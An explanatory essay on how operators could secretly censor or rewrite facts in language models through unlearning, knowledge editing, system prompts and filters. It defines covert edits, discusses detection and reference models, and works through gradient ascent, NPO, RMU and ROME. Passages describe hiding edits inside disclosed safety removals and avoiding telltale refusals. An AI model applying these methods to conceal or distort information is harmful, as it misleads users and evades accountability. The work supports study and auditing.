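# Covert censorship of language models through unlearning and knowledge editing

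## How a language model acquires knowledge, and where its answers can be changed

Machine unlearning and knowledge editing are techniques for changing the information a language model can give its users, without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material. Knowledge editing replaces one factual answer with another. Researchers developed both for ordinary purposes such as deleting personal data and correcting outdated facts. But an *operator* (whoever controls a deployed model, whether its developer, a company hosting it, or a government running it) could use the same techniques to secretly remove or rewrite facts, viewpoints or history that it dislikes. How far that could go depends on how a model acquires facts and on how many points there are at which someone can change an answer before it reaches a user.

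### From a prompt to an answer

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. If the text is "The Space Needle is in downtown", a competent model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this sentence in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to study how GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, recalls facts.

A program called a *tokenizer* first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most sentences can be cut in many ways, but the tokenizer always cuts a given sentence the same way, as Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Tokens Remember*. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer, an *attention* step mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward* step transforms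 the result. Both steps consist largely of multiplying by numbers called *weights*, of which GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion.

A language model stores facts as numbers spread across its weights, with no entry that reads "Space Needle: Seattle". Meng and colleagues traced how a model recalls 1,000 factual statements and proposed that the feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve properties of the Space Needle while the model processes the last token of that name. Attention in the higher layers then carries the result to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction.

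That prediction is a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software draws a token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries.

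Engineers usually work with the natural logarithm of each probability, the *log-probability*. It is zero when a token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, gives the example of a model labelling a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" gets −0.0214, "Positive" −4.8219 and "Negative" −5.6293, which correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Log-probabilities help detect alterations to a model because they can change even when the visible answer doesn't. If an alteration lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 98% to 70%, most users would still see "Seattle", but its log-probability would have fallen from −0.02 to −0.36.

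### How the fact gets in

Weights get their values from training. During *pre-training*, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. "Seattle" becomes likely after "The Space Needle is in downtown" because travel guides, news stories and captions in the training text repeatedly connect the two. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially modify afterwards.

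Pre-training produces a *base model*, which continues text but has not been specifically trained to answer questions. *Post-training* adds that training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal strengthens desirable outputs and a penalty weakens undesirable ones. The developer then combines the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. When a user asks ChatGPT where the Space Needle is, the answer comes from the whole system, of which the weights are only one part.

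### Where an operator can change the answer

There are six places to intervene, and they differ a good deal in speed and in how much they give away.

| Place | Who can change it | How quickly | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Weeks or months, since a new pre-training run has to follow | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Post-training | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights | Much sooner, since it starts from a finished model | The new answer, but not its cause |
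| Targeted change to the weights | The developer, or anyone else who holds the weights | Sooner still for a single fact | The new answer, but not its cause |
| System prompt | The developer, and any company that builds a product on the model | At once, by editing text | Usually nothing; some companies publish the text |
| Retrieved documents | Whoever runs the search tool or document store | At once | The sources cited, if the product lists them, but not the ones left out |
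| Output filter | Whoever runs the service | At once | Often a blocked or vanishing answer |

**Training data.** If a developer deleted every mention of the Space Needle before pre-training, the model would never learn where it is. But finding every mention is hard. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, gives the example of searching a trillion tokens for all Harry Potter references. The results that Casper and colleagues review also suggest that filtering works better for large subjects than small ones, since it can durably remove whole scientific or engineering domains but not niche science topics. Filtering is a slow and imprecise way to remove a single fact. A developer may also train on text that a state has already censored. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for what a model picks up from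 such text, which can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

In **post-training**, the developer could train the model on conversations in which it responds to questions about the Space Needle with a *refusal* (a reply that declines to address the question) or a vague change of subject. This requires no access to the original training data. Outsiders who have a model's weights also do this kind of training. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of downloadable text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

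**A targeted change to the weights** is meant to alter how a model handles particular material and leave everything else alone. Meng and colleagues designed a method that makes a model associate the Space Needle with Paris by rewriting one matrix of weights in one layer. Most unlearning and knowledge editing is of this kind, although the distinction from post-training is loose because many unlearning methods are short runs of fine-tuning.

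**The system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation, without changing the model's weights. Liu describes the crudest way to use it for forgetting, which is to tell the model to pretend not to know who Harry Potter is. The model's provider and a company building on the model can each add instructions, and *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) notes that these parties cannot fully see one another's constraints. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and many instruct the model not to reveal them. System prompts can be changed quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) documents that Elon Musk's company xAI deleted an instruction about politically incorrect claims from the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, on 9 July 2025 and added a similar one three days later. Outsiders can follow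 those edits only because xAI publishes the prompts.

**Retrieved documents** are texts that a product finds by searching the web or a database and inserts into the prompt. Developers use them to keep a model up to date without repeating pre-training. An operator can also shape answers by choosing what the search returns, and a document can supply a fact missing from the weights. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn that evidence of removal from a model does not establish removal from a deployed system, because document stores, caches and long-term memories can reintroduce the material.

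**The output filter** is a separate program that blocks or replaces an answer after the model has written it. Operators add filters partly because training does not control a model tightly enough. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about services in China, which face strictly enforced content rules. A filter is quick to change and reliable for known phrases, but a user who sees an answer disappear halfway through a sentence is unlikely to think the model didn't know it.

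An operator who wants a change to go unnoticed therefore has a reason to make it in the weights, where it leaves no text to leak and no blocked message on the screen. Anyone who copies the model also copies the change, but does not copy the service's system prompt, document store or filter.

### Unlearning and knowledge editing as technical tasks

*Unlearning* starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted material. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a training procedure $A$ applied to a dataset $D$ produces weights $\theta = A(D)$. The *forget set* $D_f$ is the part of the data that the model should lose, and the *retain set* $D_r$ is everything else. The ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced, $A(D_r)$. An unlearning procedure $U$ is meant to reach this result without full retraining, by computing new weights $\theta_u = U(\theta,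 D_f)$ from the old ones. Unlearning is *exact* if $\theta_u$ and $A(D_r)$ have the same probability distribution over the randomness in the algorithms, and *approximate* if the distributions are only close. Matching answers on a finite list of questions does not meet the exact standard, and a refusal does not by itself show that the material has been removed.

Large language models usually can't be compared against this ideal, because nobody pays to retrain a model just for the comparison. When the target is a fact or a concept rather than a list of documents, even the forget set is uncertain. Liu observes that the statement "Biden is the US president" is scattered across news articles, books and casual messages, and asks what a model that had lost it should say about Biden instead. Developers have to choose examples to stand in for the full forget set and decide what the model should answer.

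*Knowledge editing* leaves no such gap, since the replacement is part of the request. Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, $(s, r, o)$: here, the Space Needle, its location, and Seattle. A request to edit adds a new object, $e = (s, r, o, o^*)$, with $o^*$ being Paris. Baser and colleagues give three conditions for success:

- *Reliability*: the model gives the new object a high probability when the prompt asks for the fact directly.
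- *Generalization*: it also gives the new object when the question comes in other words, such as "Which city would I visit to see the Space Needle?"
- *Locality*: its answers on unrelated matters, such as the location of the Statue of Liberty, stay largely as they were.

The original motive for unlearning was legal. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. As Liu recounts, a search engine could comply by removing links from its index, but a trained model has no index, and that difficulty prompted the early research. Copyright became another motive after it was clear that models could reproduce protected text from their training data and newspapers had begun to sue.

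Another motive for unlearning was to remove dangerous knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses using it to remove knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons from a model while keeping the model's other abilities, but argues that it cannot be a complete solution. According to *ConceptGuard* (2026), other measures are not enough because filtering a concept from the training data would also remove its harmless uses, and attackers can get around a model's training to refuse.

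Editing meets a more mundane need, since facts change after training while a model's weights stay fixed. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to name Claudia Sheinbaum as president of Mexico, whether it is asked who the president is or who currently leads the country.

Liu sorts these purposes into two kinds. *Access revocation* covers private and copyrighted data, where the owner wants the data back and may demand proof. *Model correction* covers stale or harmful knowledge, where a developer may accept a model that behaves well enough in tests. Neither $U$ nor $e$ contains a term for the purpose. Xu and colleagues include an authorising party when they describe a removal request, but this is a rule for the people handling the request and doesn't affect the computation. Similarly, $o$ can be a date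 in a country's history as well as the name of an outdated president.

### Who can look inside

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, inspect, run and alter. Baser and colleagues count more than 395,000 open-weight text-generation models and variants on the sharing site Hugging Face as of August 2026. A *hosted* model runs on the operator's computers, and users send it questions through a website or a programming interface. The operator can replace a hosted model at any time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that many providers offer a fixed version under a fixed name, but that customers have no practical way to check that the model has stayed the same. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after complaints in April 2025, but it cannot recall the copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b that people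 have already downloaded. Because those copies stay the same, outsiders can compare later versions with them.

Researchers also distinguish *black-box* access, where they see only a model's answers, from *white-box* access, where they can also see its weights and internal activity. Some hosted services provide slightly more than black-box access. When Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log-probabilities on request, for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

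The two distinctions do not always match. A person who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company's website has black-box access to the version that company runs, which may differ from the one others can download. White-box access covers only the finished weights. The developer usually keeps the training data and the history of changes private, so someone with all of a model's weights may still be unable to tell whether it lacks a fact because the fact was rare in the training text or because somebody removed it.

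## What counts as covert censorship of a model

A model can lack a fact for innocent reasons, so a gap in its answers doesn't prove censorship. Consider an invented case. A model can describe how soldiers shot forty striking miners in 1974. After an update, it says only that the strike ended that year. The update is a *covert edit* if it meets four conditions:

- *Subject*: it changes what the deployed model tells users about a fact, viewpoint or event.
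- *Motive*: the operator makes the change because it, or someone whose wishes it follows, dislikes what the content would lead people to think. Doubts about accuracy do not count, and neither do fears of practical misuse, such as building a weapon.
- *Selectivity*: the change affects that content much more than comparable content, such as other strikes of the same decade.
- *Secrecy*: the operator does not tell the people who rely on the model that it has changed how the model treats that content.

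The definition covers any method, from unlearning to a system prompt. It applies whether the account of the shooting is gone from the weights or the model still holds it but no longer states it. Some researchers who develop unlearning methods acknowledge that people could use them for covert censorship. *Replay What Matters* (2026), which presents one such method, warns that people may misuse unlearning to "suppress information or obscure accountability".

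### What each condition rules out

The subject condition rules out changes to a model's style and skills. Training a model to give shorter answers, or to stop writing malware, does not change its account of the past.

Motive separates a covert edit from error correction and censorship bias, which are both more common. If historians establish that the soldiers shot thirty-eight miners and the operator changes the model's number to match, the operator is correcting an error. Censorship bias occurs when a new version of the model omits the shooting because it was trained on censored newspaper reports of the strike. Users then get the same misleading answer as they would after a covert edit, but the operator did nothing to hide the shooting.

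Accurate information can also be unwelcome. ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship* reports that official cremation statistics began disappearing from Chinese government websites and social media in mid-2023. The statistics had shown a large jump in cremations after the zero-COVID policy ended, contradicting official claims about the death toll. An operator that made a model forget those figures for the same reason would meet the motive condition.

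If the missing knowledge is not selective, the most likely explanation is a general loss of quality. Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, and a smaller model may lose knowledge of obscure events of every kind. An operator could make the censorship of one shooting look like this general loss by deleting all of 1970s labour history, so the comparison has to include material well outside the suspected area.

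An operator that publishes a list of events its model will not discuss, including the shooting, is moderating openly. This may still be severe censorship, but users know to look elsewhere. Secrecy alone proves little, because undocumented changes are normal. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that companies' moderation of social topics shifted over time without documentation and varied even between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the test requests, while its GPT-5 refused 1.2%.

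A notice counts as disclosure only if it is specific enough for someone asking about the miners to learn that the operator has altered the answer. A general notice that a service moderates content is not enough. According to ChinaFile, the Chinese authorities cannot publicly list certain banned topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, because a list would undermine the effort to erase them. Users may therefore know that a service censors without knowing whether it has censored the answer they received.

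Outsiders can test for subject and selectivity by asking a model questions, and for secrecy by reading what the operator publishes, but motive is harder to test. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared how 14 models describe political figures. Because intent is often impossible to assess, they use the word "censorship" without requiring it to be deliberate. That definition suits a survey of what users are missing, but it would also cover the shrunken model and the one trained on censored newspapers. If the definition does include motive, an outsider may be able to show a selective, undisclosed change and still be unable to prove a covert edit.

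Other researchers define censorship by the form of the answer. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) covers only explicit refusals caused by political sensitivity and sets aside historical revisionism and selective framing. That definition would exclude the most effective covert edits, which avoid refusals because a refusal alerts the user that something is missing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, also counts vague answers and the omission of key terms. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, distinguish censorship, which makes information inaccessible, from manipulation, which distorts it. A covert edit can do either, though unlearning is better suited to censorship and knowledge editing to manipulation.

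### Hard cases

Suppose a politician asks an operator to delete a true report about an undeclared payment because of what voters would think. If the operator deletes it without telling users, the deletion is a covert edit, whether or not it is lawful. This holds even if the request rests on privacy law and the operator complies only to avoid a fine, because the operator is still acting on the politician's wish to hide the report from voters. Deleting the politician's home address is different, because the concern is what a stranger could do with it.

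A single request can mix the two. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a request to "forget Stephen King", which could refer to facts about the novelist's life, his books, quotations from them or discussion of their adaptations. An operator that agrees to make a model forget a politician must also decide what the request covers, and could remove a voting record along with an address.

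Suppose next that a developer announces that it has removed knowledge useful for making biological weapons, but keeps the exact list secret because it would help an attacker. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) gives the example of step-by-step instructions for synthesising pathogens, which clearly belong on the list. Removing them is not a covert edit, since the developer has announced the category and objects to what a reader could make with the instructions. But outsiders cannot check whether the list stays within the category. A government could press the developer to add the 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Removing knowledge of the leak would be a covert edit hidden inside a legitimate one. An independent reviewer with access to the list could catch it without publishing the rest.

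Borders raise a different problem because sometimes there is no agreed fact. If two governments sign a treaty that moves a border, an operator that updates its model is correcting stale information. If only one of them claims that the border has moved, a careful answer would describe the dispute. But a knowledge-editing request specifies only one new object, $o^*$, so using one government's claim makes the model present a disputed border as settled. An operator that does this quietly to please that government has covertly edited a viewpoint. Users may also struggle to check the new answer. The historian Glenn Tiffert wrote in *30 Years After Tiananmen* (2019) that historical maps had become almost impossible to obtain in China, especially those that touch on disputed boundaries.

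An edit can be covert even when the policy behind it is public. Suppose the owner of a company announces that it will retrain its model on a "corrected" history. Elon Musk has come close to this by publicly promising to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, an example Ball and Hackemann cite. The plan is not covert, since anyone can read it and choose another model, but it does not reveal which events will change. If the miners' shooting then disappears from the model and no published list includes it, the company has made a covert edit.

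A court might also order an operator to remove an account of a corruption case and forbid the operator to mention the order. According to *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, when news of a suppression breaks, people first ask whether a government did it or a company gave in to pressure. The answer affects who deserves the blame, but not whether a covert edit took place. If the order exists to spare a powerful defendant embarrassment, all four conditions hold, even if the operator fought it. A temporary order that protects a jury from prejudice is harder to classify, because the court does object to what some people might think, but only the jurors, and only until the verdict. In either case, requiring operators to disclose their changes would not help, because the notice would have to come from the court.

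The last case is a model that omits an event without denying it. Noels and colleagues call this *soft censorship*, and use *hard censorship* for refusals, error messages and preset replies. To measure omissions, they prompted the models with "tell me about" and the name of each of 2,371 political figures. Another model then recorded whether each description mentioned certain good or bad acts, such as advancing human rights or committing genocide. If a large enough share of the models mentioned an act, the researchers counted its absence from any other model's description as soft censorship.

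Such an omission can be a covert edit, because people who have never heard of the miners' shooting won't learn about it from a model that describes it only when asked by name. However, the survey's method would miss some false answers. The researchers discarded the 8.8% of descriptions that did not broadly match Wikipedia, partly because they thought a provider was unlikely to deliberately steer a model into making things up. Knowledge editing can do that, and the researchers would have discarded any description it had made badly wrong.

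### Missing articles in Chinese law journals

The closest precedent for covert edits comes from digital libraries. In *Peering down the Memory Hole* (2019), published in the *American Historical Review*, Tiffert showed that Chinese databases of academic journals, comparable to JSTOR, had silently removed articles. According to Graeme Smith, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tiffert was about to throw away his paper copies of journal articles from the 1950s because his library subscribed to digital versions. On a hunch, he checked the databases first and found that something was wrong.

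He then compared the paper issues of *Political-Legal Research* and *Law Science*, the dominant academic law journals in China in the 1950s, with the digital versions. The issues from 1956 to 1958 contain a debate about judicial independence, the presumption of innocence and whether law stands above politics and class, followed by fierce denunciations of the people who had defended those ideas. Rebecca Tushnet, reviewing the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that 63 articles from those years were missing online, more than 8% of the articles and 11% of the pages. The missing articles included many lead articles and most of one side of the debate.

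The same 63 articles were missing from two databases that had long carried them. According to History News Network's *China's Cover-Up*, one was the government-sponsored National Social Sciences Database, and the other was the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, which has ties to Tsinghua University. Tiffert could not establish when the articles had disappeared.

Users of the databases had almost no chance of noticing the omissions. The online tables of contents gave no sign of them. One database displayed page numbers, so a very careful reader could have spotted a jump, but the other left page numbers out. Both databases had the same gaps, so comparing them would not have helped. Few libraries outside China hold complete print runs to check against, and the surviving volumes are fragile and often stored off-site.

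The paper copies settled the matter because printers had made them decades before the deletions, and nobody in Beijing could alter a volume on an American shelf. Tiffert could also use them to list all the missing articles and study why they had gone. The databases almost always lacked the work of certain scholars, especially those influenced by the West who had fallen foul of the party line. Phrases such as "rule of law" and "rightist elements" also seemed to mark an article for removal. The most heavily censored author was Yang Zhaolong, a legal expert who had been sentenced to twelve years in prison, according to beSpacific's *On The Fragility of Our Knowledge Base*. Tiffert then built an algorithm that identified the disfavoured articles with a reported success rate of 95%. Accidental gaps would not be so predictable, so the pattern is good evidence of motive even without a censor's confession.

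Smith reports that 87% of the pages of another journal, *Studies in Law*, were missing for 1978 and 1979, when China was rebuilding its legal system. He adds that the historian Timothy Cheek had found censorship within articles as well as whole articles missing. In *30 Years After Tiananmen*, Tiffert predicted that AI programs would soon continually rewrite archives to suit current politics. A censor who alters a language model may not need to alter the archive, because people who get their history from the model may never check the archive.

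### What could serve as a model's paper copy

For an open-weight model, a copy that someone downloaded before the change can serve the same purpose as the printed journal. It is a *reference model*, an earlier or independent version to compare with the suspect one.

A hosted model leaves no such copy. A record of its answers can survive if somebody questioned it beforehand and saved the replies. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* shows that outsiders can keep such records. But they cover only the questions somebody thought to ask, and perhaps nobody asked about the miners' shooting.

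Models from other developers are another option, and Noels and colleagues use them when they measure omissions against a consensus. But these models could share an omission if their developers obey the same government or train on the same censored text, just as the two Chinese databases were missing the same 63 articles.

None of these substitutes is as good as paper for detecting censorship. A journal has a table of contents and numbered pages, so a missing article leaves a noticeable gap, but no list exists of what a model ought to know. A model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so a single omission is weak evidence. The printed journals predated the databases by decades, but an operator can edit a model before releasing it, so even the earliest available copy may contain the change. Books and newspapers could still prove that the shooting happened, but not that the model had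 ever been able to describe it.

### Is all alignment censorship?

Some critics would reject the distinction between covert edits and ordinary safety work. In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel define censorship as the intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations. Alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend, makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, so every refusal that a developer trains into a model fits this definition. On this view, suppressing information about the miners' shooting and suppressing a recipe for a pathogen are both censorship.

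Wang and Göksel object to the word "alignment" because it makes censorship sound purely beneficial and draws attention away from the companies and states that decide what to suppress, though they do not think censorship is always wrong. They point out that in the months before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse general questions about voting procedures, such as registration and mail-in ballots. ChatGPT also refused to explain lock-picking, although people freely share guides to it on Instagram. They expect such caution to spread, because US law makes it hard to hold a platform liable for what its users post but may not protect a company from liability for its own model's output.

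They are right about the techniques. Ball and Hackemann, who support alignment research, agree that every form of alignment suppresses or alters a model's output in some way. But acts that share a technique can still differ in important ways. In *Silencing oneself, silencing others*, the anthropologist Matei Candea observes that calling something censorship marks it as an illegitimate form of silencing. If the word covered every refusal, it would lose that use, and people would need a new word for what happened to the miners.

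Ball and Hackemann draw the distinction by the circumstances of a change. They call a use of alignment misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, which include access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see the decision or do anything about it. This test considers the purpose of a change, whether the operator discloses the change, and whether it is *contestable*, meaning that the people it affects can challenge it. A published policy of refusing to explain pathogen synthesis, with a way for biologists to appeal, does well on all three criteria, while covertly deleting a model's knowledge of a massacre fails all three.

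Purpose is the weakest part of the reply, because an operator can always claim a good one and a government can call almost any fact a threat to public order. Ball and Hackemann concede that judgements about the limits of free speech depend partly on the background of the person judging. Disclosure and contestability are easier to check, and Wang and Göksel themselves call for both, through standard transparency reports and a process for appealing against what companies suppress.

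Another case from Chinese studies shows that disclosure can help reverse censorship. In 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked access in China to 315 articles and book reviews in *The China Quarterly*, on the instruction of a Chinese import agency and without the journal's consent. The journal's editor, Tim Pringle, published the complete list. Academics protested, and the journal's *Updated message from the editor* soon reported that the press intended to restore everything. Disclosure does not guarantee that result. Springer Nature, a larger publisher, blocked more than 1,000 of its own publications and, according to Tushnet, in effect defended this as something it had to accept to do business. But readers could not protest the removal of the 63 law articles while they did not know the articles were gone.

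## How facts are removed or replaced, and what it costs

An operator who wants a model to stop describing the miners' shooting can use training to remove the account from the weights, as most unlearning methods do, or replace it with another account, as knowledge editing does. Either change can damage knowledge the operator meant to keep. How practical a covert edit is depends on the extent of that damage and the work needed to limit it.

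### Training a model to forget

Ordinary training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. For a question $x$ with the answer $y$, the loss is $L = -\log p(y \mid x)$, which is the log-probability with its sign reversed. The training software computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise it fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, follows the gradient instead, using examples from the forget set:

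$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \nabla L(D_f)$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights and $\eta$ the step size. After enough steps, the model assigns almost no probability to the account of the shooting.

This process has no natural end, because the loss grows without limit as the probability of an answer approaches zero. Each step's push on a token's score is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so the push is small while the model is confident of the token and grows as the model forgets it.

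Gradient ascent also harms other knowledge, because different facts share the same weights. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out the effect of a single step. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the average gradients on the forget set and the retain set, an ascent step changes the loss on the retain set by about

$$\Delta L_r \approx \eta \, g_r \cdot g_f$$

When the gradients for the forget set and the retain set point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the model gets worse at the material it should keep. If the two sets were identical, forgetting one would mean forgetting the other. In tests on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, the dot product was about 50% larger when the retain set included paraphrases of the forget set. By this measure the miners' shooting would be hard to remove, because the operator wants the model to keep what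 it knows about the strike, and the same sentences often describe both.

*Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hossain and Kagal, 2025) compared several methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can compare a model that has unlearned them with one that never read about them. The unlearning methods had to make Llama-2-7B forget a tenth of the questions.

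| Model | Probability of correct answers, forget set | Probability of correct answers, retain set | General usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned the forget set | 0.148 | 0.989 | 0.614 |
| Gradient ascent | about $10^{-35}$ | about $10^{-35}$ | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | about $10^{-31}$ | 0.548 | 0.589 |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.848 | 0.942 | 0.538 |

Gradient ascent made the model useless. *Gradient difference*, which combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, kept the model useful, although the probability of the retained answers fell by almost half. A model never trained on text about an author still gives the correct answers some probability, but gradient difference pushed that probability to almost zero. Training the model to say "I don't know" suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, since the correct answers kept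 a probability of 0.85. None of the standard unlearning methods that Hossain and Kagal tried produced a model statistically similar to the one that had never learned the material.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a brake to gradient ascent. It takes its name from preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO uses only rejected ones, namely the forget set. Its loss compares the probability that the current model gives an answer, $p_\theta$, with the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives it, $p_0$:

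$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f} \left[ \log \left( 1 + \left( \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} \right)^{\beta} \right) \right]$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the brake takes hold. Training lowers this loss, which approaches zero as the answer becomes impossible and cannot fall any further. Writing $r$ for the ratio $p_\theta / p_0$ and differentiating gives the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by

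$$\frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient from each example to be forgotten by a factor that starts at one. With $\beta = 1$, the factor falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start, so examples the model has already forgotten almost stop affecting the weights. But the loss has no term for the retain set, so NPO slows the damage to retained knowledge without preventing it, and developers usually add ordinary training on retained examples.

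Chen and colleagues control the damage more directly. Their algorithm specifies how much the forget loss must rise at each step, then picks the step that harms the retain set least. If no step can achieve the required rise without harming the retain set, the algorithm stops. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, only this approach and gradient difference improved results on both sets at once.

*Representation steering* works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The best-known version is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for a piece of text, and $h_0(x)$ the list that the same layer produced in the original model. RMU adjusts a few layers to lower

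$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f} \lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r} \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets its length and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. For the forget set, the later layers now receive noise in place of information about the topic. For the retain set, the second term keeps the activity close to what it was. The creators of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge, introduced RMU to degrade such knowledge selectively. It suits broad subjects better than single events, and noise inside the model can lead to garbled answers, which would be conspicuous in a history lesson.

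### Writing a new fact over an old one

Knowledge editing usually needs only one example of the new fact. The classic method is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues used to change a model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris. ROME treats part of a feed-forward step as a memory. As *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains, the first half of the step produces a list of numbers $k$, the *key*, and a matrix $W$ converts it into another list, the *value* $v = Wk$. Roughly, the key identifies the Space Needle and the value carries what the model has stored about it, including its location.

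*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) divides an edit into two stages. The first stage finds a value that would make the model output "Paris" after the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". The software runs the prompt with various random prefixes and adjusts the chosen layer's output at the last token of "Space Needle" until "Paris" becomes likely. This produces a target value $v^*$ to go with the Space Needle's key $k^*$, without changing any weights.

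The second stage changes $W$ so that $k^*$ returns $v^*$. Let the columns of a matrix $K_0$ be keys from ordinary text, which represent everything else that the model should go on remembering. ROME looks for the change $\Delta$ that disturbs their values least:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; \lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W + \Delta) k^* = v^*$$

Write $C = K_0 K_0^\top$ for the covariance of the ordinary keys, and $d = v^* - W k^*$ for the gap between the new value and the old one. The method of Lagrange multipliers, which finds a minimum under a constraint, gives $\Delta C = \lambda k^{*\top}$ for some list of numbers $\lambda$, so that $\Delta = \lambda k^{*\top} C^{-1}$. Substituting this into the constraint gives $\lambda = d \,/\, (k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*)$, and the edited matrix is

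$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{d \, k^{*\top} C^{-1}}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

The change is a single column multiplied by a single row, which mathematicians call a matrix of rank one. The formula also gives the side effects. For any other key $k$, the value shifts by

$$\Delta k = d \cdot \frac{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}$$

The fraction measures how far $k$ overlaps with the edited key. If there is no overlap, nothing changes.

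A small example shows both effects. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that every key at first returns itself. The Space Needle has the key $(1, 0)$, and the editor wants it to return $(0, 1)$. The gap is $d = (-1, 1)$, and the formula gives

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

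The key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(0, 1)$, as intended. The key $(0, 1)$, which has no overlap with the edited key, still returns $(0, 1)$. But the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0, 1.4)$. If that key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the edit has unintentionally corrupted a fact about that landmark.

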